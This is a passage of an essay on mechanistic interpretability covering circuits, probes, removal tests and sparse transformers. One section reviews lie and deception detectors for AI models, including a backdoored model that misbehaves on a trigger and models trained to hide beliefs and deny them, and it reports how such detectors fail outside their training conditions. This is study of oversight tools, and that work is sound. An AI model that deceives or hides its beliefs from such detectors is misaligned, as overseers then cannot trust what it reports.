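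An auditor, by contrast, needs a complete list of the circuits that pass. Méloux and colleagues could produce one because their networks were tiny, and Yavuz could because he considered only 12 neurons. A complete list might also be practical for a network trained to have simple circuits. But in the smallest GPT-2, the number of possible subsets of connections has nearly 10,000 digits, so researchers can only sample them, by repeating the search from different starting points or penalising overlap between circuits.

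It may be more informative to ask what all the circuits share. This presupposes that they share something, which is false of heads 1 and 2 in the example. Even when the circuits do share a part, that part may not be able to do the task by itself. The 11 connections common to Chen and colleagues' IOI circuits could nearly do it, but in Makou and colleagues' largest model, the connections common to every condition recovered only 14 per cent of the full circuit's accuracy. Those found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of it, so asking what *most* of the circuits share can be more useful.

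The set of connections shared by all known circuits for a behaviour can shrink but never grow as more circuits are found, so any account of it is provisional. When Chen and colleagues ran 20 searches for IOI that differed only in their random starting points, the resulting circuits had 20 connections in common. When they also penalised overlap, the number fell to 11.

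## If a concept can be read from a layer, does the network use it?

Yavuz found neurons that a model needed for questions about capital cities but that showed no sign of carrying information about particular capitals. Conversely, a layer can contain information about Paris that nothing later in the network uses. Researchers usually find such information with simple classifiers called probes. If a probe can tell from layer 12 whether a text is about Paris, answering "where does the network represent Paris?" with "in layer 12" assumes that the network itself represents and uses whatever a probe can read.

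### What a probe's accuracy measures

To train a probe for Paris, a researcher

1. collects texts and labels each one +1 if it is about Paris and −1 if it is not;
2. runs the network on every text and saves the activations of one layer, h;
3. finds weights w and a constant b that make the score w · h + b positive for texts labelled +1 and negative for the others;
4. applies the same formula to texts left out of the training and counts how many it classifies correctly.

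The network's own weights stay the same throughout.

The fourth step is essential. Suppose there are 500 training texts and the layer has 1,000 activations. Requiring a score of exactly +1 or −1 for each text gives 500 equations with 1,000 unknown weights. If no text's list of activations is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have a solution whatever the labels are.

A linear probe with two weights can fit two texts whichever way they are labeled. Suppose text A has activations of 1 and 2, and text B has 2 and 1. Weights of −1 and 1 give A a score of 1 and B a score of −1, and weights of 1 and −1 reverse the scores. With enough activations, a researcher could label 500 texts by tossing a coin and still train a probe that matches every label. On new texts labeled the same way, it would be right about half the time.

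High accuracy on new texts shows that the activations carry information correlated with the label, in a form that a weighted sum can extract. Low accuracy is weaker evidence, because the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum can't extract. Suppose that a text is about Paris exactly when only one of two neurons is on. The two neurons together determine the label, but a linear probe can get at most three of their four combinations right. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) makes the general point that a failed linear probe does not show that information is absent.

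A more complex probe might succeed, but it might do so by computing the concept itself. If a layer contains two numbers and the probe can add, the probe can output their sum even if the network never calculated it. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend the simplest probe that works.

### Control tasks and untrained networks

A probe can also do well on new texts by memorising the labels of words that appeared in training. Hewitt and Liang (2019) measured this effect in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. Their probes used the activations of ELMo, an early language model, to give each word one of 45 grammatical tags, such as noun or verb. For comparison, they invented a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag. Nothing about English connects "cat" with tag 17, so a probe can succeed only by memorising each word's tag. Selectivity is their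 term for a probe's accuracy on the grammatical tags minus its accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| linear | 97.2 per cent | 71.2 per cent | 26.0 points |
| with one hidden layer | 97.3 per cent | 92.8 per cent | 4.5 points |

The two probes look equally accurate on the real tags, but the second memorises so well that we can learn little about ELMo from its accuracy. The control also changed which layer looked better, because the linear probe was slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer but more selective on its second.

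*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects to the design of the control task. The task always gives a word the same random tag, but a word such as "run" can be a noun or a verb, so the task may be trivial in a way that real language is not.

Untrained networks are a useful comparison for probes, as they were for sparse autoencoders. *The Long Delay to Arithmetic Generalization* (2026) examines networks that read numbers written in base 8, where the last digit alone determines the remainder on division by 2, 4 or 8. Probes could read these remainders from a network with random weights. Someone who probed only the trained network might have reported that it had learned to represent them.

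### Removing what the probe reads

To find out whether a network uses the information, researchers have to change its activations. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, erased one property at a time from BERT's final list of 768 numbers. If w is a probe's direction, the formula

new h = h − (h · w ÷ w · w) × w

removes the part of h that lies along it. For example, if h is (3, 4) and w is (1, 0), the new h is (0, 4), and the probe gives every text the same score. A second probe can often find the property along another direction, so they kept training and removing probes until a new one did no better than always guessing the most common label. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions.

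BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly before any removal.

| Property | Probe accuracy (guessing) | Directions removed | Words right afterwards | Words right after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| part of speech | 89.5 (13.2) per cent | 585 | 12.3 per cent | 56.5 per cent |
| names of people, places and so on | 93.5 (86.1) per cent | 133 | 83.1 per cent | 92.6 per cent |
| start of a phrase | 85.1 (59.3) per cent | 36 | 94.2 per cent | 93.8 per cent |

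The probe could identify where phrases start much more accurately than guessing, but BERT performed just as well without that information. Across the six properties tested, probe accuracy did not correlate significantly with how important a property was to BERT's performance, though six is a small sample for a correlation.

Removal tests can wrongly suggest that a network uses a property, or that it doesn't. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (2024) says a removal should be complete, leaving none of the property behind, and selective, leaving other properties alone. Elazar and colleagues checked selectivity by giving BERT the correct parts of speech back and retraining its last step, which restored accuracy to 92.7 per cent. They erased information just before the final prediction. When information is erased earlier in a network, Barez and colleagues note, an unchanged output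 is weaker evidence that the network doesn't use it, because the network may have a backup.

A large effect doesn't show what role the information played, either. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares this problem to one in zebra finch research. Suddenly silencing one brain region stops the birds singing properly, but birds with permanent damage to that region recover their song. The sudden silencing also disturbs the regions that receive signals from it, so the immediate effect exaggerates the silenced region's role.

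### Reading and use in recent models

The difference between readable and used information is easiest to see in a task with known rules. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) studies networks trained on nested brackets. After "( [", the next closing bracket has to be "]", so a network needs information about which bracket opened last. Probes could read this information, as well as the nesting depth and the distance between brackets in the nesting structure. Removing the directions for depth and distance had almost no effect on performance, while blocking attention to the last open bracket made performance collapse. These are different interventions, so their effects aren't strictly comparable, but the first result is enough to show that the networks hardly depended on the directions from which probes read depth.

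Using probes to find where a network represents a concept can even lead to the wrong layer. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examines networks that count the objects in a picture. In the last layer, probes read the count well from the activations at the objects' positions, but patching those activations had no effect. In the middle layers, patching the same positions changed the network's answer, although probes could read little of the count there.

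Even when a network depends on a probe's direction, the probe's weights may be a poor guide to why. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that reads from Google's Gemma-2-9B whether a statement is true. They told the model to give the wrong answer, "True" or "False", to each statement. Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1 per cent of the answers, so the model did depend on it.

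They then looked for the sparse-autoencoder features responsible. Ablating the 16 features whose directions had the largest dot product with the probe's weights changed only about 7 per cent of answers. But a feature's contribution to the probe's score is its activation multiplied by that dot product. A feature with a dot product of 0.9 and an activation of 0.1 adds 0.09, while one with a dot product of 0.3 and an activation of 4 adds 1.2. When the researchers also took activations into account in choosing features, ablating 16 of them changed 17.6 per cent of answers, nearly as many as ablating the whole direction.

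The paper's title claims more than its main result shows, because here the readable direction did affect behaviour. In one layer of one model, the responsible features could not be read off the probe's weights.

Liang, Cheng and Wajid (2026), in *Decodable but Not Actionable*, gave eight open models engineering sketches written out as text and compared how well probes and the models' own answers identified the relation between two shapes, such as parallel or tangent. Random guessing would score about 0.125, and a perfect score is 1. Probes scored 0.68 to 0.73, and the models' answers scored 0.03 to 0.34. Probes on untrained networks of the same design scored 0.17 to 0.22 lower, so training had made the relations easier to read.

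The models could probably use the information better than this gap suggests. The probes were trained on thousands of labelled pairs, while the models were given no examples. Three models improved substantially after further training on just 400 pairs, which suggests that part of their difficulty was giving the answer in the required form.

Whether a model uses a representation can also depend on the task. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context*, Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) named each square of a hidden grid with an unrelated word. Models from the Gemma 3 and OLMo 2 families read the names of the squares along a long walk, in which each step went to a neighbouring square. The models' activations came to mirror the grid, so that neighbouring squares had similar activations.

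The models could reliably name a valid next square when the walk was part of their own reply. They often failed when the walk was in the user's message and they had to continue it in their reply, although their activations mirrored the grid just as well. Lepori and colleagues call a representation inert in a context if a probe can read it but it doesn't affect the response. Their evidence comes mainly from comparing prompts rather than changing activations, so it doesn't prove that the models used their representation of the grid even when they succeeded.

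Whether a network uses a readable concept also varies between models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) looked for directions that link a concept to the broader one it belongs to. In Llama 3.1 8B, these directions were readable and had a fairly strong influence on the next word. In Qwen3 14B, they were often readable but had little influence.

### What makes a representation about Paris?

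Even if a direction is readable and the network uses it, it may still be unclear what the direction represents. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the vehicle of a representation (the neuron, direction or pattern that carries it) from its content (what it represents). Researchers use "feature" for both vehicles, such as feature 812, and contents, such as Paris. Someone who asks "where does the network represent Paris?" is looking for a vehicle and presupposes that some vehicle has Paris as its content.

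A probe can't establish that the network uses a concept, because the probe's labels come from the researcher. Almost every text about Paris is also about the capital of France, so a probe trained to detect one will usually detect the other. To separate them, a researcher could write a story in which France has moved its capital to Lyon. If the direction the probe found becomes active for Lyon, and the model relies on it to answer questions about where the government sits, "the capital of France" describes the direction's content better than "Paris" does.

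*Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026) includes a similar test in its definition of what a model encodes about cause and effect. A probe must recover the right causal direction and give the opposite answer for a nearly identical text with the direction reversed. Comparison probes must also do no better than chance.

Correlation is also weak as a theory of content because it cannot account for mistakes. The direction might also be active for texts about the Eiffel Tower replica in Las Vegas. Its activity would then correlate best with "Paris or the replica", and if correlation alone determines content, the direction would represent that odd combination correctly. Most people would rather say that the network misrepresents Las Vegas as Paris, but this requires a standard for what the direction is supposed to indicate.

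Williams and colleagues base such a standard on function. On the view they describe, a representation's function is to carry information about something so that the system can behave appropriately towards it. The direction would represent Paris if later layers used it in ways that suit Paris, such as to name the Seine as the river. Other philosophers look for a structural match between activations and the world. The hidden grid had such a match but seemed to have no effect in some tasks, so structure without use doesn't seem to be enough.

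Removal tests don't settle whether the network uses the concept. Williams and colleagues cite the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, who argues that the repeated removal used on BERT cannot distinguish the supposed content from another property correlated with it.

### Where is the deception feature?

This question presupposes more than the one about Paris. Philosophers usually define deceiving as intentionally causing someone to have a false belief, and lying as asserting something one does not believe. Williams and colleagues point out that it is highly controversial whether even the best models have beliefs and intentions in the relevant sense. If models lack them, a feature could perfectly separate misleading outputs from honest ones and still not be a deception feature.

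Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) illustrate the problem in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* by comparing two animals with a poker player. A stick insect's shape misleads predators and an opossum plays dead by instinct, but a poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to believe. The researchers want to detect behaviour like the poker player's, but a model trained to give wrong answers to anyone called Alice may be more like the opossum.

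A false statement can have other innocent explanations. A model told to play a dishonest character may only be following instructions, and some prompts seem to change what a model believes, so that its false statement is sincere. To label an example as deception, a researcher has to know the model's beliefs and goals. Smith and colleagues think this is difficult at best, and that for current models there may be no definite answer.

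One solution is to define deception by its effects, so that a model deceives if its answers predictably mislead people. Williams and colleagues reply that this undermines the reason for looking inside the model, which was that its internal states matter as well as its behaviour. They are more sympathetic to treating belief as a matter of degree, so that researchers can ask how closely a representation resembles a belief.

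An auditor can use a lie detector without first knowing whether the network uses what the detector reads. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, distinguish a weak hope for lie detectors from a strong one. The weak hope is that a detector will help auditors, even if it only responds to something that tends to accompany lying. The strong hope is that it will support confident claims about what a model believes.

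A detector can be useful even if the network doesn't use the concept it reads. Barez and colleagues describe a model trained to misbehave when it saw a trigger, such as the year 2024. Researchers built a detector in 2024 from the difference between the model's activations for "yes" and "no" answers to questions such as whether it was doing something dangerous. The detector scored above 0.99 on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. It would be just as useful if the misbehaviour were only an automatic response to the trigger.

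*AgentDecept* (2026) applied a probe to activations from GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed records of tasks that Google's Gemini had carried out. The probe detected runs in which Gemini had falsified something, with an AUROC of 0.979. It was not reading a belief or intention inside Gemini, because the activations came from a different model.

That score makes the detector sound better than it would be in practice. With a threshold that gave false alarms on 2 per cent of neutral turns, the probe caught 56.8 per cent of the falsified runs. With a false alarm rate of 1 per cent, it caught 18.9 per cent, and there would still be 100 false alarms in every 10,000 neutral turns.

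A detector that relies on a correlation can also fail when circumstances change. *Rift* (2026) reports a probe that was trained on lies about one subject, such as geography, and then detected lies about science and history perfectly. But all the lies came from the same prompt template, and the paper acknowledges that the probe may have learned to detect the template.

Cooney and colleagues tested lie detectors on cases less like those the detectors were trained on. They trained 13 models to hide something, such as a belief that the user is female, and to deny it when asked. The models' written reasoning included what they were hiding, which is some evidence that the denials were lies. When a prompt told the original models to lie, detectors based on activations or output probabilities had a typical accuracy of 0.81 to 0.85 (guessing gives 0.5). On the trained models, accuracy fell to between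 0.50 and 0.65.

Another model that judged the written reasoning scored much higher, at 0.82, partly because the researchers had selected models whose reasoning revealed the secret. Such selection is hard to avoid, since showing that a model secretly believes something is already a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues conclude that the strong hope is well beyond current methods, but that the weak hope is still plausible.

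An auditor can therefore ask which signal predicts misleading answers, under what conditions, and with how many false alarms. This question presupposes that some signal predicts them, but not that the model has beliefs or intentions.

### Four questions about the start of a phrase

"Where does BERT represent the start of a phrase?" combines four questions, and the evidence answers them differently.

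The first is whether anyone can read the start of a phrase from BERT's activations, and the probe showed that they can.

Whether BERT uses this information depends on the third question, which behaviour the researcher has in mind. In the removal test described earlier, BERT could see the word it had to predict. Elazar and colleagues repeated the test with the word hidden, which is how BERT mostly trains. Removing information about where phrases start then lowered accuracy from 57.7 to 56.9 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5. Removing information about where phrases end lowered it to 56.2 per cent, compared with 57.3 for random directions. BERT therefore seems to make slight use of phrase boundaries when it has to guess a hidden word, but not when it only has to repeat a visible one.

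The fourth question is whether the information is about phrases at all. Many English phrases begin with "the" or follow a comma, so the probe may have been detecting those clues instead, and the removal may have erased them too. To find out, a researcher would need to check whether BERT's guesses still change at the start of phrases that have neither clue.

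## What can be done with a question whose presupposition is false?

Splitting a question into parts, as with BERT and the start of a phrase, helps a researcher find out which presupposition is false. The researcher still has to decide what to do about it. In the earlier layer of five neurons, neuron 3 marks texts about board games and neuron 4 marks texts about kings and queens. Only chess activates both, so "which neuron represents chess?" has no true direct answer. There are five ways to respond:

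| Response | What the researcher says or does |
|---|---|
| Correct the questioner and stop | says that no single neuron does |
| Change the unit | asks which combination of neurons represents chess |
| Tie the question to a method | asks which neurons, ablated one at a time, make the model worse at continuing texts about chess |
| Replace yes-or-no with degree | asks how well each neuron distinguishes chess from other subjects |
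| Change the network | trains one in which a single neuron does represent chess |

### Correcting, rewording and measuring

Correcting the presupposition takes little effort, and the correction is true if the evidence is good. But people who ask which neuron represents a concept usually want to use that neuron for something, such as an alarm for texts about chess, and a correction alone gives them nothing to build it with. People can also apply a correction more broadly than the evidence supports. After researchers showed that some concepts lack a neuron of their own, many then treated neurons in language models as mostly arbitrary mixtures.

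Changing the unit keeps the purpose of the question, since neurons 3 and 4 together can trigger the alarm. But it introduces new presuppositions, which are easy to overlook because they come with the tool. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, point out that anyone who uses a sparse autoencoder assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once. Choosing the TopK variant adds the assumption that a feature is rarely both weak and important.

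Tying a question to a method can remove nearly all of its presuppositions. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) ask on which inputs setting a single weight to zero changes the model's predictions, rather than what the weight represents. Their question has a true answer for every weight, even if the answer is "none", but the answer is only about that intervention. Hase and colleagues found that tracing and editing answer different questions, though both had seemed to locate facts. Leaving the method out of a question risks the same confusion.

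Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also wanted to know whether a person could describe those inputs, and they measured this by degree. A language model writes a short program that picks out certain places in a text, such as letters that follow a quotation mark. The researchers then remove the weight everywhere except in those places and calculate

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight only in those places − normal loss) ÷ (loss without the weight − normal loss)

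They repeat the calculation with the weight active everywhere except in those places, and call the result the inverse. The description's score is the smaller of the recovery and 1 minus the inverse.

Suppose the normal loss is 2.000 and removing the weight raises it to 2.010. If the loss is 2.002 with the weight active only where the description applies, the recovery is 0.8. If it is 2.009 with the weight active only elsewhere, the inverse is 0.1. The score is then 0.8, above the researchers' cut-off of 0.75. They also reject any description that applies to more than half of all places, because a description that applied everywhere would otherwise get a perfect score of 1.

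A score preserves differences that a yes or no would hide, but applying a cut-off turns the score back into a yes or no, and nothing about the network makes 0.75 the right cut-off. Ayonrinde and Jaburi quote a remark by Dmitry Vaintrob: "There is only interpreting a neural network at a given scale of precision." They add that somebody also has to choose how to measure precision.

### An activation function that favours single neurons

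The remaining response leaves the question alone and changes the network. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, tried this shortly before they published their toy models. They replaced the usual activation function in a language model's MLP layers with

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

where x is the list of totals that the layer's neurons compute. Softmax turns the list into shares that add up to 1, with much larger shares for the larger totals. If four neurons have totals of 4, 0, 0 and 0, the first keeps an activation of about 3.8. If they have totals of 2, 2, 2 and 2, each ends up with 0.5. The two lists have the same length as arrows, but the first keeps about 95 per cent of its length and the second only a quarter. A concept therefore has a stronger effect if it relies on one neuron than if it is spread over four.

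By itself, the change made models perform like ordinary models 30 to 50 per cent smaller. Elhage and colleagues recovered the lost performance by adding a LayerNorm, a step that rescales a layer's activations to a standard size.

Some of the researchers looked at texts that strongly activated each neuron, without knowing which model the neuron came from. They spent a minute or two on each neuron and called it interpretable if one rule explained at least 80 per cent of its strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35 to about 60 per cent. In the largest model, with 64 layers and 50 billion weights, it rose only from 33 to 42 per cent. One possible reason is that larger models use more sophisticated concepts, which take longer than two minutes to recognise.

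The added LayerNorm may also have undone part of SoLU's benefit. When a layer's activations are all small, LayerNorm scales them up, so a concept spread thinly over many neurons can regain the strength that SoLU took away. One of the researchers sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right". The neuron's weak activations were much more likely to involve unrelated text after the LayerNorm than before it. The check was informal and unblinded, but it suggests that SoLU made some features easier to see and others harder.

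Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure, because a neuron's strongest activations show little about what it does when it is weakly active, especially in a model designed to make the strongest activations easy to interpret. SoLU made it more reasonable to ask what a neuron does when it is strongly active, but a list of the neurons' meanings may still leave out some of what is in the layer.

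### Networks with very few connections

In an ordinary transformer, the type of network behind most language models, nearly every neuron connects to every entry of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. A neuron with so few connections can't easily share a concept with many others.

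They wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers each, such as whether to close quoted text with a single or double quotation mark. For each task, they trained an on/off switch for every node, meaning a neuron or a single number that some part of the network reads or writes, to find the smallest circuit that still did the task well. They held the switched-off nodes at their average activations. At equal performance, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models, which have no such limit on their weights.

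The quotation-mark circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, few enough to describe in full:

1. In the first MLP, one neuron is positive for any opening quotation mark. Another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. Near the end of the network, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark.
3. The head copies the value of the second neuron to the end of the text, where it determines the closing mark.

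"Which neuron represents the kind of quotation mark?" has a true direct answer for this network on this task. That answer doesn't always hold for other text, since only some of the nodes Gao and colleagues checked kept a single meaning across all the training data. In circuits for harder tasks, some concepts were still spread over several nodes that also had other functions.

Another circuit shows why some questions should be answered with a level rather than yes or no. To determine whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "open bracket" signal over the text so far. The value of a single node then has three meaningful levels, one each for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. Asking whether that node is on or off would presuppose only two levels.

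Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, largely because the chips that run neural networks multiply whole blocks of numbers and can't efficiently skip scattered zeros. Making a model sparser also makes it less capable unless it is made larger. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and they don't expect anyone to build a leading model this way.

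### Circuits the network may not use

A small circuit in a sparse network can still misdescribe the network. A researcher who repeated the experiment with models trained on short English stories also found that sparse models usually had smaller circuits. But the same search found a circuit for a task the model couldn't do, which was to produce "is" after sentences about a man and "when" after sentences about a woman. About 30 nodes did this with more than 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 for the sensible version of the task, choosing "he" or "she".

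In another test, the model had to continue sentences such as "When Leo was at the shop, Mia urged" with "him", the pronoun that matches the first name. Every example used in the search had one male and one female name, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the pronoun that didn't match the second name. Many of the 77 successful searches found only this shortcut, which fails when both names have the same gender. The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81 per cent in such cases, so it couldn't have been relying on the shortcut.

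The circuits also differed internally from the full model. One attention head attended mainly to the name in the full model but equally to every word in the circuit, where it still worked because the nodes it copied from were active only on names. Some nodes changed meaning once the search had removed the rest of the network.

These results count against the search more than against sparse training. They also apply less directly to the OpenAI circuits, because the replication set removed nodes to zero instead of their averages. Using averages gave larger circuits, with about 100 nodes for the pronoun task, which the researcher thinks may have been more faithful. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits would fail a stricter test, in which replacing a supposedly irrelevant activation with any value it takes on other text must make no difference. Removing varying subsets of the other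 nodes might help, because the search could no longer rely on a single set of removals whose effects cancel out.

Circuits can also be incomplete. In *Sparse Transformer* (2026), circuits of 20 neurons reproduced a small story model's predictions well for 14 of 16 prompts. Ablating these circuits typically cut the probability of the predicted word to about an eighth of its original value, but for some prompts much of that probability remained, which suggests that the model had other routes to the same word.

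### Do the answers carry over to ordinary networks?

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim avoided the problem of choosing a circuit by testing one weight at a time. They wrote each description from one piece of text and then tested it on ten others:

| Model | Nonzero weights that passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 37.3 per cent | 15.0 per cent |
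| sparse story model | 21.4 per cent | 9.6 per cent |
| dense story model of the same design | 13.2 per cent | 1.5 per cent |
| Pythia, 70 million weights (dense) | 12.0 per cent | 0.4 per cent |

The difference between the two story models is good evidence that sparse training makes single weights easier to describe. It also means that an answer about a particular weight in a sparse model is unlikely to have a counterpart in a dense one. Removing weights after training does not necessarily help either. *Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) found that doing so made the weights of an image-recognition transformer more modular, but not its computation.

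A sparse model's method of computation may carry over to dense models even when its individual weights don't. Because the bracket circuit takes an average, its signal should weaken in a long list. If 2 of 10 tokens are open brackets, the average is 0.2, but if 2 of 40 are, it is 0.05. Gao and colleagues correctly predicted that the sparse model would leave out a closing bracket on long lists. Dense models of similar ability made the same mistake. This suggests that they use a similar method, though other mechanisms could also fail on long lists.

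They also trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translated activations between the two at every layer. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to produce the other mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. The dense model had only four layers, and each bridge works much like a sparse autoencoder, so training choices could affect the results.

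### Are there correct questions to find?

All five responses assume that some questions about a network are better than others, but researchers disagree about what makes them better. Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that a network can handle new inputs only because it has learned some of the structure in its training data. They say this learned structure is already an explanation of the network's behaviour, and researchers can extract it. An extracted explanation is faithful to the extent that its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. The pronoun circuit that attended equally to every word would fail this test even when it produced the right pronoun.

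They also argue that each network has only one such underlying explanation. To support the idea that the explanation's parts are real, they adapt a well-known argument from the philosophy of science, that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were not at least roughly true. But success supports every explanation that predicts equally well, and Méloux and colleagues found many such explanations for one tiny network.

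Williams and colleagues reject the idea of a "One True Decomposition". Biologists study ecosystems, organisms, organs and cells without assuming that any one of these is the correct level, and a mechanism at one level can be a single part at the next. Williams and colleagues recommend judging a way of dividing up a network by how well it helps people understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene. On this view, it isn't necessarily a problem if a larger autoencoder splits a feature that a smaller one left whole.

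The two sides are closer than they sound, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi agree that the best explanation depends on what people already understand and what they want to do. The two sides still disagree about whether the network determines a single right answer once people have fixed their purpose and level of detail. The comparison with biology doesn't settle this, because descriptions of cells and of organs are at different levels and don't compete.

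In *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott doubt that there are compact mechanisms to find. They compare a large model to the weather, which nobody predicts by tracking individual molecules. They argue that if a paragraph could explain what a leading model's terabytes of weights do, a far smaller model should have been able to do the same work. A short explanation would also leave out the unusual cases, where many of the dangers are. They prefer to start from patterns across many neurons and use them to detect and change traits such as honesty.

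Their argument about size is strong against a short explanation of a whole model but weak against a short explanation of one behaviour, since the quotation-mark circuit is tiny even though it sits in a much larger model. They also cite a long record of disappointing results, including a months-long study of a 70-billion-parameter model that found a group of components that worked less well when the task's format changed slightly. Results have improved since they wrote, though mostly for simple behaviours. Patterns across many neurons can also be parts of a mechanism, so studying them isn't necessarily an alternative to looking for mechanisms.

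Neither side can yet show how much of a large model people could understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say their programme depends on a conjecture they call Explanatory Optimism, which is roughly that people can understand most of what matters to a network's behaviour. They offer no argument for it. If it is false, many why-questions that accept only humanly understandable reasons will have no true answer, however carefully researchers word them.

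### Can any question be repaired?

In 1987 the philosophers Philip Kitcher and Wesley Salmon objected that van Fraassen's theory of questions puts no limits on the relevance relation, which determines what kind of reason counts as an answer. If someone asks why John F. Kennedy died on 22 November 1963 rather than on another day, and accepts only astrological influences as reasons, then the position of the planets at his birth counts as an answer. Without limits on the relation, almost any true statement can explain almost any other.

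With the same freedom, a researcher could trivially repair a question about a network. They could decide that rain in Lyon is the only acceptable reason why the model outputs "Paris" rather than "Rome". If it is raining there, the question has a true direct answer.

Rain in Lyon seems to fail van Fraassen's tests for a good answer, since it doesn't favour Paris over Rome. But the researcher could choose a longer reason that passes them: "it is raining in Lyon, and if it is raining in Lyon, the model says Paris rather than Rome." This reason is true whenever it is raining in Lyon and the model says Paris, it guarantees the outcome, and there are no other acceptable answers to compare it with.

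Few researchers would deliberately explain an output that a model doesn't produce, but a search can do something similar by accident. The search for circuits accepted any small set of nodes that gave the right outputs, so it produced an apparent reason for "is" and "when", even though the question falsely presupposed that the full model says those words in those sentences.

One could reply on van Fraassen's behalf that a scientific question takes its relevance relation from accepted science, which excludes astrology. This is reasonable, but it means that science, rather than the theory of questions, determines what counts as relevant. Interpretability has a partial standard of its own, because researchers can require that changing whatever is cited as a reason would change the output. This requirement excludes the rain, though researchers can still disagree about which changes to try.

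Naik and Turán (2020), in *Explanation from Specification*, propose that the user should say in advance what kind of explanation is acceptable. A chemist, for example, might require that a network's classification of a molecule be explained by some part of that molecule. The designer must then produce explanations of that kind or show that it can't be done. Naik and Turán admit that this passes part of the problem to the user, and it wouldn't prevent a user who sincerely believed in astrology from specifying astrological explanations. But researchers could no longer choose the standard after seeing the result.

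The objection weakens the theory as a way to repair bad questions more than as a way to diagnose them. Once the relevance relation is fixed, it is still a matter of fact whether any single neuron makes the difference between Paris and Rome. But the theory can't say which replacement question is worth asking. Knowing why someone asked the original question helps with that choice. If they wanted to find the chess neuron to build a chess alarm, loosening "represents" until neuron 3 counts would give the question an answer, but the alarm would also go off for draughts.

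### False assumptions that help

Rejecting every question with a false presupposition would rule out a lot of good science. The school formula for a pendulum's period assumes that the force pulling the pendulum back is exactly proportional to the angle of its swing, which is not true of any real pendulum. The formula is wrong by less than 1 per cent for a swing of 20 degrees to each side, and by about 15 per cent for a swing of 90 degrees. Physicists can use it because they know roughly how wrong it is and when the error matters.

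Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, defend a similar approach to studying how networks learn. One of their examples is the deep linear network, which has many layers but no activation functions, so it can only compute weighted sums. It is a poor description of a language model, but researchers can work out its training exactly and use the results to form expectations about real networks. Simon and colleagues add that a good theory should include an account of where it stops working. Ayonrinde and Jaburi are stricter. They accept that explanations built on idealisations can give useful rules of thumb, but don't count an explanation as mechanistic if the things it refers to aren't real.

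The assumption that every concept has its own neuron can be useful in the same way. It led Olah and colleagues to neurons that do detect curves. In the layer of five neurons, a researcher who assumes there is a chess neuron and looks for the best candidate might choose neuron 3, which marks board games. If nine in ten texts about board games concern chess, 90 per cent of its alarms will be correct, but only 10 per cent will be if one in ten does. The researcher can measure this error without believing that neuron 3 represents chess. The same assumption is much more dangerous in an argument by elimination, which led to the worst candidate in the layer of three neurons.
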